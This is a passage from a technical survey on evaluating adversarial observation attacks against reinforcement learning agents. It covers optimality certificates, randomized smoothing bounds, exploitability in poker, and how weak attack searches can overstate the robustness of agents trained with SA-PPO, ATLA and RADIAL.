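| WocaR-RL | The victim's network and recorded steps | Output bounds and an extra value network | Yes with exact action sets; too pessimistic with loose bounds |
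| Advis | The victim's network and recorded episodes | Output bounds | No |
| SHIFT | The victim's network and action values, and recorded play | One diffusion model per environment, and image generation during the attack | No |
| Reward-preserving attack | The agent's network and the environment | Value functions for choosing the attack size | No; deliberately weaker |

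## How can anyone show that an attack is optimal?

The victim's return under any attack is an upper bound on its worst-case return, because the optimal adversary would leave it with that much or less. Stronger attacks lower this bound, but no number of failed attempts proves that nothing stronger exists. That takes a certificate, a proof that no adversary within the budget can push the return below some value $L$. For any attack $h$ and starting state $s$,

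$$L\;\le\;V^{\pi_{h^*}}(s)\;\le\;V^{\pi_h}(s).$$

If the two ends are equal, $h$ is optimal from that state. If they differ by $d$, the optimal adversary can lower the return by at most $d$ more than $h$ does.

### A bracket for the two-decision example

Zhang and colleagues' theorem from 2020 on the loss of value gives a certificate of this kind. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, and no perturbation within the budget moves the victim's action probabilities by more than a total variation distance of $D$, then

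$$V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi_{h^*}}(s)\;\le\;2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,D.$$

The constant is so large because the theorem has to cover games in which every changed decision loses as much reward as a decision can. Someone who knows the true action values can compute a tighter bound. By a standard result, the loss from each attacked step is at most $D$ times the difference between the highest and lowest $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ in that state.

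In the two-decision example, $D$ is 0.4. The two actions are worth 8 and 5 in $s_1$, and 10 and −10 in $s_2$, so the total loss is at most $0.4\times3+0.4\times20=9.2$. The clean return is 6.5, so $L=6.5-9.2=-2.7$. MinBest reduces the victim's return to 4.5. An evaluator with only these two results would know that the worst-case return is between −2.7 and 4.5.

Finding the optimal adversary lowers the upper bound to 0.5, and solving the Bellman equation raises the lower bound to 0.5, which closes the gap. But in a large problem nobody knows the exact action values, and using a network's estimates instead means the result is no longer proven.

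### Sampling error is a separate problem

Experimenters estimate the return under attack by averaging over a limited number of episodes, so the upper end of the bracket is uncertain. Suppose a robot's return under attack averages 800 over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 500, and a certificate guarantees a return of at least 300. The standard error is about 71, so with 95% confidence the true return under this attack is below about 916. If the average stayed at 800, running 5,000 episodes would lower that figure to about 812. More episodes would not close the gap of 500 between the average and the certified return, because that gap comes from a weak attack, a loose certificate or both.

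Picking the strongest of many adversaries adds an error in the other direction. If 50 adversaries were all equally strong, the lowest of their averages would typically fall about 160 points below the true value in this example. The evaluator can remove this bias by rerunning the selected adversary on fresh episodes.

### Small problems: checking an attack state by state

If an evaluator can list the states, proving an attack optimal takes less work than finding it. The evaluator computes the victim's value $V^{\pi_h}$ in each state, then asks whether showing a different observation just once, and following $h$ afterwards, would lower any of these values. If it never would, $V^{\pi_h}$ solves the Bellman equation and $h$ is optimal. If the largest possible reduction is $\delta$, then

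$$V^{\pi_h}(s)-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;V^{\pi_{h^*}}(s)\;\le\;V^{\pi_h}(s).$$

For example, in the three-cell grid, the victim's values under MinQ are 0, −1 and 0 in X, Y and Z. In Z, telling the victim the truth once would send it back to Y, for a value of $0.9\times(-1)=-0.9$. This is lower than the 0 it gets under MinQ, so MinQ fails the test, with $\delta=0.9$. By the formula, the worst-case return from Y is between −10 and −1, and the true value is −5.26. The optimal adversary passes the test in all three cells.

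### Reaching the lowest possible score

Sometimes the rules of a game set a lower bound on the agent's score. In MountainCar, no agent can score below −200 because of the 200-step limit. PA-AD lowered a DQN agent's average to −199.45, so no attack within the same budget could have lowered it by more than another 0.55 points. SA-RL lowered the average only to −128, so it missed the optimum by more than 71 points.

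The same argument applies to PA-AD, which reduces the victim's score to −21 in Pong and to zero in RoadRunner and Tutankham. It requires no access to the victim's network and no assumption about how the attack works. But it helps only when an attack can push the victim to the lowest possible score. It gives no useful bound for a robot whose return can fall far below zero, or for an agent that keeps half its score under every known attack.

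Reaching the lowest possible score is also weak evidence that an attack works well in general. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked standard DQN agents with ordinary ten-step PGD, which tries to make the victim take a different action. With a budget of 1/255, the attack reached the lowest possible score in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, so it was optimal there too, even though its objective ignores the future. With a budget of 5/255, the same attack left the Pong agent at −20.85. An optimal adversary could still have reached −21 by using the smaller perturbations.

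### Proving that the victim's actions cannot change

An attack can also be proved optimal by showing that no attack within the budget can change the victim's actions. If the victim's action at a step is provably the same for every observation within the budget, the adversary has no influence at that step. If this holds at every step of an episode in a deterministic environment, the victim follows the same path it would without an attack. Its worst-case return then equals its clean return, so even an adversary that changes nothing is optimal.

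The action certification rate is the share of steps at which such a proof succeeds. Oikarinen and colleagues measured it for two kinds of robust agent with a budget of 1/255. SA-DQN is Zhang and colleagues' method from 2020, which penalises a victim during training if a small perturbation could change its action. RADIAL-DQN is Oikarinen and colleagues' own method. Each score is an average over 20 games:

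| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD attack | Steps certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 89.4% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 99.8% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 97.6% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 98.1% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 99.4% |

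For the SA-DQN agent in Pong, the two bounds are equal in the games tested, unless rounding hides some uncertified steps. The remaining uncertainty is sampling error, because other games may start or develop differently. After 20 fully certified wins by 21 points, we can be 95% confident that at most 14% of games contain an uncertified step. If the victim lost all of those games by 21 points, its average score would still be about 15. With 1,000 such wins, this worst-case average would be about 20.9.

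A certification rate just below 100% is much weaker evidence. The SA-DQN agent in BankHeist has about one uncertified step in 42. If an attack changes the action at one of these steps, the agent can reach states that it never visits on its own, where nobody has checked its actions. The attacks that Sun and colleagues ran barely reduced such an agent's return, which makes a disastrous attack unlikely, but the certification rate alone puts no lower bound on the return.

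The rate also applies only to the budget tested. In Pong, SA-DQN has a higher rate than RADIAL-DQN at a budget of 1/255, but at 5/255 the PGD attack cut SA-DQN's score to −19.75 and left RADIAL-DQN's at 21.

### How loose are the bounds on actions?

Oikarinen and colleagues certify actions with the same kind of output bounds that WocaR-RL uses, called interval bounds. If the inputs to a layer lie within $r$ of $c$, and the layer multiplies them by weights $W$ and adds $b$, the results lie within $r'$ of $c'$, where

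$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r.$$

A ReLU replaces any negative bound with zero. The action is certified if the lower bound on its score is above the upper bound on every other action's score.

The two-ReLU network described earlier shows how loose this method's bounds can be. With the full budget of 1, the interval bound on the target action's margin is 5, while the true maximum is 1 and gradient search from the true observation reached only −1.5. The interval bound proves that no attack can force the target action with a budget below about 0.64. In fact, no attack can do so with any budget up to 0.9, so the method fails to prove that the victim is safe for budgets between 0.64 and 0.9.

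In larger networks the bounds usually get looser with every layer, because each layer treats its inputs as if they could all take their worst values at once. Training a network to have tight bounds, as RADIAL does, helps a great deal. Every standard DQN agent in the experiment had a certification rate of zero at 1/255. A zero rate alone doesn't show that an agent is vulnerable, but attacks did ruin these agents, so tighter bounds could not have shown them to be robust. The complete verifiers described earlier can settle many of the doubtful steps, but they need much more computation per step.

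### Certificates from random noise

Another family of certificates relies on adding random noise to the victim's observations, which makes a small shift hard to distinguish from the noise. This method doesn't require tracing bounds through the network, and it works for a network of any size. However, it certifies a modified victim that acts on noisy observations or averages its scores over them, so the certificate doesn't bound the worst-case return of the original victim.

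Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied this idea to agents that choose actions by value. They replace each action's estimated value with its average $\tilde Q(s,a)$ over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the estimates lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, the smoothed victim's action cannot change for any perturbation of Euclidean length up to

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_2)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right].$$

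Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the best and second-best actions, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the best action's value lies 60% of the way up the range and the second-best action's lies 50% of the way up. With $\sigma=0.1$, the certified radius is 0.0127.

Euclidean length combines the changes to all the pixels, so changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by the same amount gives a length 84 times that amount. A radius of 0.0127 therefore covers uniform changes of only 0.00015 per pixel, about 1/26 of a brightness level. More noise increases the radius, but it also blurs the difference between the two actions and makes the victim play worse. Wu and colleagues found that agents in Freeway tolerated noise up to $\sigma=1$, while values between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most agents in Pong. In Pong, the certified radius also rose and fell periodically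 during the game.

### Bounding the return of a whole episode

The same idea can bound the return directly, without requiring every action to stay the same. Suppose the adversary may make a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps. Laid end to end as one long list of numbers, the perturbations have a length of at most $\epsilon\sqrt H$. CROP bounds the average return under attack by

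$$\mathbb E[\text{return with noise alone}]-\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\;\epsilon\sqrt H,$$

where $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. When $\epsilon\sqrt H$ equals $\sigma$, this allows a loss of 80% of the whole range, which is usually too much to be useful.

Wu and colleagues get a tighter result for percentiles. The $p$-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the $p'$-th percentile with noise alone, where

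$$p'=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon\sqrt H/\sigma\big).$$

With $\epsilon\sqrt H=\sigma$, for example, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without one. If the episode is four times as long, the guarantee drops to about the 2nd percentile. If it is sixteen times as long, the guarantee drops to a return that only 1 in 30,000 episodes without an attack would fall below.

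CROP's derivation takes the perturbations as a sequence fixed in advance. A real adversary sees how the noise has already affected the game and can react to it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the guarantee survives this. Their adversary has a budget $B$ for the Euclidean length of all its perturbations in an episode together, and may divide it among the steps as it likes. If the victim succeeds with probability $p$ under noise alone, then under any such attack

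$$\Pr(\text{success})\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

| $B/\sigma$ | Guaranteed success rate when $p$ = 95% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |

Setting $B=\epsilon\sqrt H$ recovers CROP's percentile formula, so that formula also holds against adversaries that react. The theorem also improves CROP's bound on the average. The guaranteed probability falls by at most 0.4 for each unit of $B/\sigma$, so the 80% loss in the earlier example becomes at most 40%.

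For games with many possible scores, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to the probability of exceeding each score and add up the results. They estimate these probabilities from 10,000 episodes. By a standard inequality, all the estimates are within 1.4 percentage points of the true probabilities, with 95% confidence. In the table's example, lowering $p$ from 95% to 93.6% would reduce the guarantee at $B=\sigma$ from 74% to 70%. Running more episodes would recover at most four percentage points of the guarantee.

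The formula is the best possible for an evaluator who knows only $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a contrived game in which success depends on whether one number in the first observation, after noise, stays below a threshold. The adversary's best attack is to use its whole budget on that number. Few real games are so fragile, so the true worst case for a particular victim may be much better than the guarantee.

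The guarantee is also weak for an adversary that can change every pixel at every step. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of Pong that ends after one point, or about 100 steps. Over that game, the budget of 0.0002 per pixel from Sun and colleagues' Pong experiment adds up to $B=0.168$. Keeping $B/\sigma$ at 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels. With a budget of 1/255 per pixel, the standard deviation would have to be more than three times the full range from black to white. For a complete game of Pong, Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates didn't hold up as the game grew longer.

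Kumar and colleagues got useful guarantees for smaller total attack budgets. In one-point Pong and in CartPole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed scores were higher than ordinary agents' scores under an actual attack. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents, the attack did far less damage than the certificate allowed. Smoothed agents are hard to attack well, and the researchers could not tell whether the certificate was loose or their attack was weak.

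### Searching every sequence of possible actions

Even when an adversary can change some actions, bounds on single actions can still give a bound on the return. At each step, the evaluator lists every action that the bounds cannot rule out, tries each in a copy of the simulator, and repeats this from each resulting state. Oikarinen and colleagues call the lowest total reward on any resulting path the Absolute Worst-Case Reward. If the victim and environment are both deterministic, it is a lower bound on the worst-case return, because the search covers every path an adversary could cause and perhaps some it couldn't. In a random environment, the search would also have to branch on chance events and average over them.

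The difficulty is the size of the tree. With two possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, sequences. Certifying more steps makes the tree much smaller. In a 1,000-step episode with two possible actions at each uncertified step, certifying 97.6% of steps leaves 24 branching points and about 17 million sequences, while certifying 60.2% leaves 398 branching points and about $10^{120}$ sequences. These figures assume that the certification rate stays the same on paths the victim would not normally take.

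Exact planning avoids enumerating every path by merging paths that reach the same state. The three-cell grid also has too many 100-step paths to enumerate, but the Bellman equation needs only three values. In an Atari game, different sequences of actions seldom lead to exactly the same state, so merging helps less.

CROP includes a similar search for smoothed victims in deterministic environments. It computes several radii for each state. To get the radius below which only the best $k$ actions are possible, it replaces the runner-up in the formula for $r$ with the $(k+1)$-th best action. In the earlier example with $\sigma=0.1$, suppose a third action's value lies 30% of the way up the range. A budget below 0.0127 allows one action, and a budget between 0.0127 and 0.0389 allows two. The search starts with a budget of zero, explores every path that budget allows, then raises the budget to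 the next radius at which a new action becomes possible. One run therefore produces lower bounds for a series of budgets.

Wu and colleagues compared these bounds with the results of PGD attacks. The two were equal for a wide range of budgets, which proves those attacks optimal for the episodes examined. Some of these matches are probably trivial, because the budget was too small to change any action. On Freeway, the bounds for agents trained with SA-DQN's method stayed close to the attack results even at larger budgets. In Pong, the search gave a guarantee above zero only for small amounts of noise and a narrow range of budgets. Agents with the same score under attack sometimes had very different guarantees.

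### The greedy shortcut

Because the full search is so expensive, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed the Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which follows a single path. At each step the evaluator does the following:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on each action's score within the budget.
2. List the possible actions, which are those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.
3. Force the victim to take the possible action that its own network rates lowest on the true observation.
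4. Add the reward to the total and move to the next state.

The computation required grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. But the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case return, because the method makes two errors, one that raises the result and one that lowers it.

The reported value can be too high because the method is greedy. Take the two-decision example with a victim that always picks $a_1$, and suppose the adversary can force either action in both states. In $s_1$, the victim rates $a_1$ at 10 and $a_2$ at 5. The greedy method forces $a_2$ and reports 5, whereas the optimal adversary lets the victim continue to $s_2$ and leaves it with −10. The value can also be too low because interval bounds may count an action as possible when no perturbation can cause it, as in the earlier example with scores of $x+1$ and $x+0.9$. If such an action loses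 the game, the method reports a loss that cannot happen.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy method with the full search on the first 80 steps of Freeway, to see whether the agent would get its first point in time. At three of the five budgets, the two methods agreed in every episode. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy method overestimated the worst-case reward in the other three. The agreement is good, but the task suits the greedy method. The chicken gets its point by walking forward across a road, so almost any other move does harm immediately, and an adversary has little reason to wait. The full search also measures the Absolute Worst-Case Reward, which may itself be lower than the true worst case.

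Elsewhere the greedy figure can be very far from the result of an attack. All of these agents faced a budget of 1/255. A3C is a close relative of the A2C algorithm:

| Agent | Game | No attack | PGD attack | Greedy Worst-Case Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A3C | Pong | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Ordinary A3C | BankHeist | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 |
| SA-DQN | RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | RoadRunner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

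The A3C agent in Pong appears perfectly robust under the attack but appears to fail completely under the greedy method. Either the interval bounds are loose enough to include actions no adversary could cause, or the attack is weak. Sun and colleagues brought an A2C agent's Pong score down to −13 with about an eighth of this budget, so a weak attack seems to be at least part of the explanation, though the two agents have different networks. The RADIAL-DQN agent's greedy score in RoadRunner is slightly higher than its score without an attack, but the difference is within the noise.

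### Exact and learned attacks in poker

In some two-player games, researchers can check how close a learned attack comes to the optimum because they can compute the optimum exactly. If one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary decision process, just as an adversary does. The optimal strategy in that process is called a best response. It uses legal moves instead of false observations, but the problem of finding it is the same.

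Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has $9.17\times10^{17}$ game states. Visiting each once would take ten years at three billion states per second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that reduces the work to 76 days on one processor, or about one day on 72. The method goes through the public events of a hand (the bets and the shared cards) and handles all of a player's possible private cards together. Where suits don't matter, it also treats hands that differ only in suit as the same, which makes the game tree 21.5 times smaller.

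They then computed the exact worst case for programs that had entered a 2010 poker competition. Exploitability is the average amount that a best response wins per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet). A player who always folds loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win about 50. Rockhopper was the competition's top-ranked program:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
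|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Ordinary matches gave almost no hint of how much a program could lose in the worst case. Hyperborean.IRO and PULPO did about equally well against Rockhopper, but a best response would win three times as much from PULPO as from Hyperborean.IRO. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a later strategy for this game that even a best response can hardly beat.

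In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) used such exact results to test a learned best response. Their attacker combines a neural network with a tree search. Before each move, it calculates the probability of every hand the victim might hold, given the victim's known strategy and bets so far. It draws hands from that distribution, plays out possible continuations against the victim's real strategy, and uses the network to estimate the value of positions it doesn't play to the end. The results are then used to train the network. Each experiment used about 128 specialised AI chips to play the games and four more to train the network.

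They also ran local best response, an older method that looks only a short way ahead and judges positions by a simple hand-written rule. The figures are the attacker's winnings in limit hold'em, in the same unit as before but added up over both seats at the table:

| Victim | Exact best response | Learned | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
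| Plays at random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

The learned attacker fell 3% short of the possible winnings against the player who always calls, about 10% short against the random player, and 11% short against the player who always raises. In smaller games, it usually came within 5% of the exact value. Local best response did slightly better against the player who always calls, because its hand-written rule happens to describe that player exactly, but it missed over a third of the possible winnings against the random player.

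These results are encouraging for learned attacks, but the victims in the table are very simple players that ignore their cards and make huge mistakes. The shortfall against the random player averages about 420 per hand over the two seats, which is roughly the entire exploitability of Littlerock, the weakest program in the 2010 table. Someone whose attack fell that far short against a competent program could conclude that the program had no weakness.

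## Can a failed search be mistaken for a robust agent?

It can, and this has happened even with agents trained to resist attacks. One such agent, which controlled the Ant robot, had a return of 3,412 under Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack of 2020. With the same budget, SA-RL cut the agent's return to 2,511 and PA-AD cut it to −1,296. The agent's worst-case return was the same throughout, so the lower returns came from better attacks.

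### How researchers train agents to resist attacks

The Ant agent came from SA-PPO, the counterpart of SA-DQN for robots. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to PPO's usual training objective:

$$\kappa\sum_s\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big)$$

The penalty measures the largest change in behavior that any perturbation within the budget could cause. The MaxDiff attack tries to maximize the same change. If the penalty's weight $\kappa$ is too large, the agent reacts too little to its observations and plays badly. With $\kappa=1$, a Hopper agent scored only 1,436 without an attack, compared with 3,705 for the value the researchers chose.

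ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains the agent and an SA-RL adversary in turns. The adversary learns for one batch of steps against a fixed agent, then is held fixed while the agent learns from falsified observations. The best version also uses SA-PPO's penalty and gives the agent a recurrent network, so it can compare current observations with earlier ones. PA-ATLA, by Sun and colleagues, does the same with a PA-AD adversary.

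RADIAL uses interval bounds on the network's outputs. For a DQN agent that takes action $a$, Oikarinen and colleagues penalise every other action $y$ whose range of possible scores overlaps with that of $a$:

$$\sum_y\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)\cdot\max\big(0,\,\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\eta\big)$$

Here $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ are the upper and lower bounds, and the margin $\eta$ is half the difference between the two scores. Suppose action $a$ scores 10, two alternatives score 9.9 and 4, and an attack could move each score by up to 3.5. The first alternative overlaps more with $a$ but adds only 0.7 to the penalty, while the second adds 24, because mistaking the first for $a$ would hardly matter. RADIAL-A3C applies the same idea to an agent that outputs action probabilities. RADIAL-PPO, which is used for robots, minimises an upper bound on PPO's loss under attack.

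### Scores under stronger attacks

Sun and colleagues ran several attacks on the same robust agents. Each score is an average over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Training | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
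| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

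The ATLA agent for Ant looked like the best of its generation when it scored 3,765 points under SA-RL, but it scored only 220 under PA-AD. The weaker attacks, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, also did not reveal a large difference between two defences. The ATLA and PA-ATLA agents for Ant scored within 75 points of each other under each of these attacks, but 2,766 points apart under PA-AD.

PA-AD may not have found the worst case either, since its optimality theorem doesn't cover agents with memory, such as these ATLA agents. In Sun and colleagues' own Hopper results, the PA-ATLA agent scored 2,521 points under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, probably because it had learned in training to resist PA-AD in particular. This is a counterexample to their suggestion that an agent with a high score under PA-AD is very likely to withstand other attacks.

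On Atari games, Sun and colleagues attacked the same networks that Oikarinen and colleagues had trained and released. With a budget of 3/255, PA-AD cut the RADIAL-DQN agent's score in RoadRunner to 1,366, while MinBest, the same kind of attack as in the agent's original tests, left it at 9,808. In BankHeist, with the same budget, the RADIAL-DQN agent's score fell from 1,060 to 801 under MinBest, 460 under MinBest with momentum, and 397 under PA-AD.

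### Training against a weak attack

An agent can learn to resist one attack while staying vulnerable to others. Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper agent against a step-by-step attack by Pattanaik and colleagues. The agent scored 2,755 without an attack and 2,681 under the attack it had trained against. Under another attack, SA-RL, it scored 291, less than half the score of an ordinary agent under the same attack.

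Sun and colleagues saw a milder version of this in BankHeist, with a budget of 1/255. An A2C agent that had trained against MinBest scored 948 without an attack, 927 under MinBest and 704 under PA-AD. The training did help, because PA-AD reduced an ordinary A2C agent's score to 436. But a test with MinBest alone would have shown a loss of 2%, when the worst-case loss was at least 26%.

A search can also fail inside the defence. To compute SA-PPO's penalty, the trainer has to find the perturbation that changes the agent's behaviour most. One option is a gradient search that starts from the true observation. The behaviour hasn't changed at that point, so the penalty is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and the search needs random noise to start. Andam and colleagues found that the original code scaled this noise wrongly, so that it almost vanished early in training. Other researchers built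 their defences on the same code and inherited the error. With too little noise, the trainer underestimates how much the agent's behaviour can change and penalises it too little. The SA-PPO agents in the table avoided the problem because their trainers used output bounds instead of a gradient search, but the ATLA agents were probably affected.

### Agents that held up

Some robust agents have withstood every attack so far. The RADIAL-A3C agent scored 30,854 in RoadRunner without an attack and 29,768 under PA-AD with a budget of 3/255, a difference well within the noise. In BankHeist, a budget of 1/255 had no effect, but a budget of 3/255 cut its score from 847 to 620. These agents had an easier task than most because they saw one frame at a time instead of four, so an adversary had fewer input values to change.

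The best result on a robot comes from Andam and colleagues' tests of RADIAL-PPO on HalfCheetah. The agent scored 4,054 without an attack and 4,028 under the strongest of 2,328 learned adversaries. Tripling the budget from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered its score under Robust Sarsa by only seven points. Either this agent is very stable or something about it defeats all three attacks in the test. Raising the budget until the agent fails would help tell which, since every attack should succeed at a large enough budget.

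The result doesn't carry over to other agents trained with the same method. Li and colleagues trained their own RADIAL-PPO agent for HalfCheetah, and its score fell from 4,739 to 1,327 under the Robust Sarsa attack.

### The chance of missing a strong adversary

Both SA-RL and PA-AD depend on settings such as learning rates, and nobody knows in advance which settings will work. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained many SA-RL adversaries against each agent. In the Walker2d comparison described earlier, only one of SA-RL's 216 settings brought the agent's return below 2,000.

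An evaluator who tried 20 of those settings at random would miss the good one with probability $196/216$, or 91%. They would need to try 108 settings for an even chance of including it, and 206 for a 95% chance. An evaluator who missed it would probably conclude that the agent loses little under attack, although SA-RL can cut its return by three quarters. A random search is much less likely to fail with PA-AD. About a fifth of its settings brought the return below 2,000, so 20 random ones would all fail to do so only about 1% of the time.

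These odds come from a completed grid, and an evaluator with 20 results can't know them. The number of adversaries trained is also a poor guide to whether the search is nearly finished. Suppose the evaluator trains $n$ adversaries with randomly drawn settings, then $n$ more. The strongest of all $2n$ is equally likely to be in either batch, so the second batch has a 50% chance of beating the first, whether $n$ is 10 or 1,000. The size of the improvement is more informative. If doubling the search lowers the agent's score from 1,100 to 1,090, the search may be close to finished, at least for that attack. If it lowers the score from 4,000 to 1,100, the next doubling may find an even stronger adversary.

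Copying the best settings from an earlier paper doesn't solve the problem. Andam and colleagues ran PA-AD with 432 settings against agents from six defences and listed the strongest 5% for each, about 22 settings. The lists had little in common, so an adversary tuned against one defence may be a weak test of another.

Random sampling can save some of the work of searching for attack settings. For Robust Sarsa attacks on PA-ATLA agents, the same researchers compared a full grid of 144 settings with random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings. None of the random searches beat the grid, but the larger ones came closer.

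### No attack is strongest on every agent

Recent papers test against more attacks than earlier ones did. In 2025, Li and colleagues used random noise, a step-by-step attack based on action values, MaxDiff, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. In 2026, Andam and colleagues used only three of these, but for each agent they trained 1,296 PA-AD adversaries, 600 SA-RL adversaries and 432 Robust Sarsa value functions. They note that earlier work typically used between 30 and 216 adversaries and often didn't report which settings it had searched. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* also notes that early defenses that only smoothed the agent's behavior failed against stronger attacks.

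The table counts how often each attack left the lowest score in four studies of simulated robots:

| Study | Agents | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 28 | 5 | 23 | Not yet available |
| Sun and colleagues, 2021, robust agents | 12 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 20 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | 18 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

SA-RL and PA-AD each did best in the study that introduced them, perhaps because their inventors knew best how to tune them. The results for PA-AD differ between the last two studies, perhaps partly because they ran different versions of it. Li and colleagues' version pushes the agent's action in a chosen direction, while Andam and colleagues describe one that pushes it towards a target action.

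Robust Sarsa's wins are surprising because it ignores its own future attacks, while the other two methods plan ahead. In Zhang and colleagues' results, an ATLA agent for HalfCheetah without memory scored 2,709 points under the learned "optimal" attack (SA-RL) and 2,170 under Robust Sarsa. That gap could be chance, as could most of the other four, because scores under Robust Sarsa varied greatly between episodes. But two of the five agents also appear in Sun and colleagues' table, as the ATLA agents for Walker2d and HalfCheetah. PA-AD brought both more than 2,000 points below their lowest earlier scores, so SA-RL had clearly missed the optimum on those two.

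The most striking case in Andam and colleagues' tests is a PA-ATLA agent for Walker2d, which scored 5,781 without an attack, 4,701 under SA-RL, 3,737 under PA-AD and 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. An evaluator who used only SA-RL and PA-AD, the two attacks with an optimal formulation, would have trained 1,896 adversaries and still reported a worst-case score more than twice the one under Robust Sarsa.

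### Bias from choosing the lowest score or the best agent

The bias from reporting the lowest of many noisy averages grows slowly with the number of adversaries. If all the adversaries were equally strong, the bias would be about 2.25 standard errors with 50 adversaries, 2.65 with 150 and 3.5 with 2,328.

This bias is far too small to explain the results on Ant. Against the SA-PPO agent, the standard error was about 130 points, so choosing the strongest of 50 PA-AD adversaries could account for roughly 290 points of the 3,807-point gap between the SA-RL and PA-AD scores. On Hopper, however, selection could explain SA-PPO's entire drop from 1,130 under Robust Sarsa to 1,076 under SA-RL.

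Averaging over more episodes reduces the bias faster than testing more adversaries increases it. If episode scores had a standard deviation of 500 points, the lowest of 150 averages over 50 episodes each would be about 190 points too low. The lowest of 2,328 averages over 1,000 episodes each, as in Andam and colleagues' tests, would be only about 55 points too low.

Choosing among agents creates a bias in the other direction. Andam and colleagues chose the training settings for each defence by the agents' scores under the full set of attacks, then reported those same scores. This favors robust agents, but also agents for which the search happened to miss a strong adversary. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the agent with one set of adversaries and training new ones for the final test.

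Zhang and colleagues were more cautious. They trained 21 agents with each method, ranked them by their lowest score under random noise and three older attacks, and ran SA-RL only on each method's median agent. This kept them from reporting a lucky training run. However, an agent that ranks at the median under the older attacks may rank well above or below it under SA-RL.

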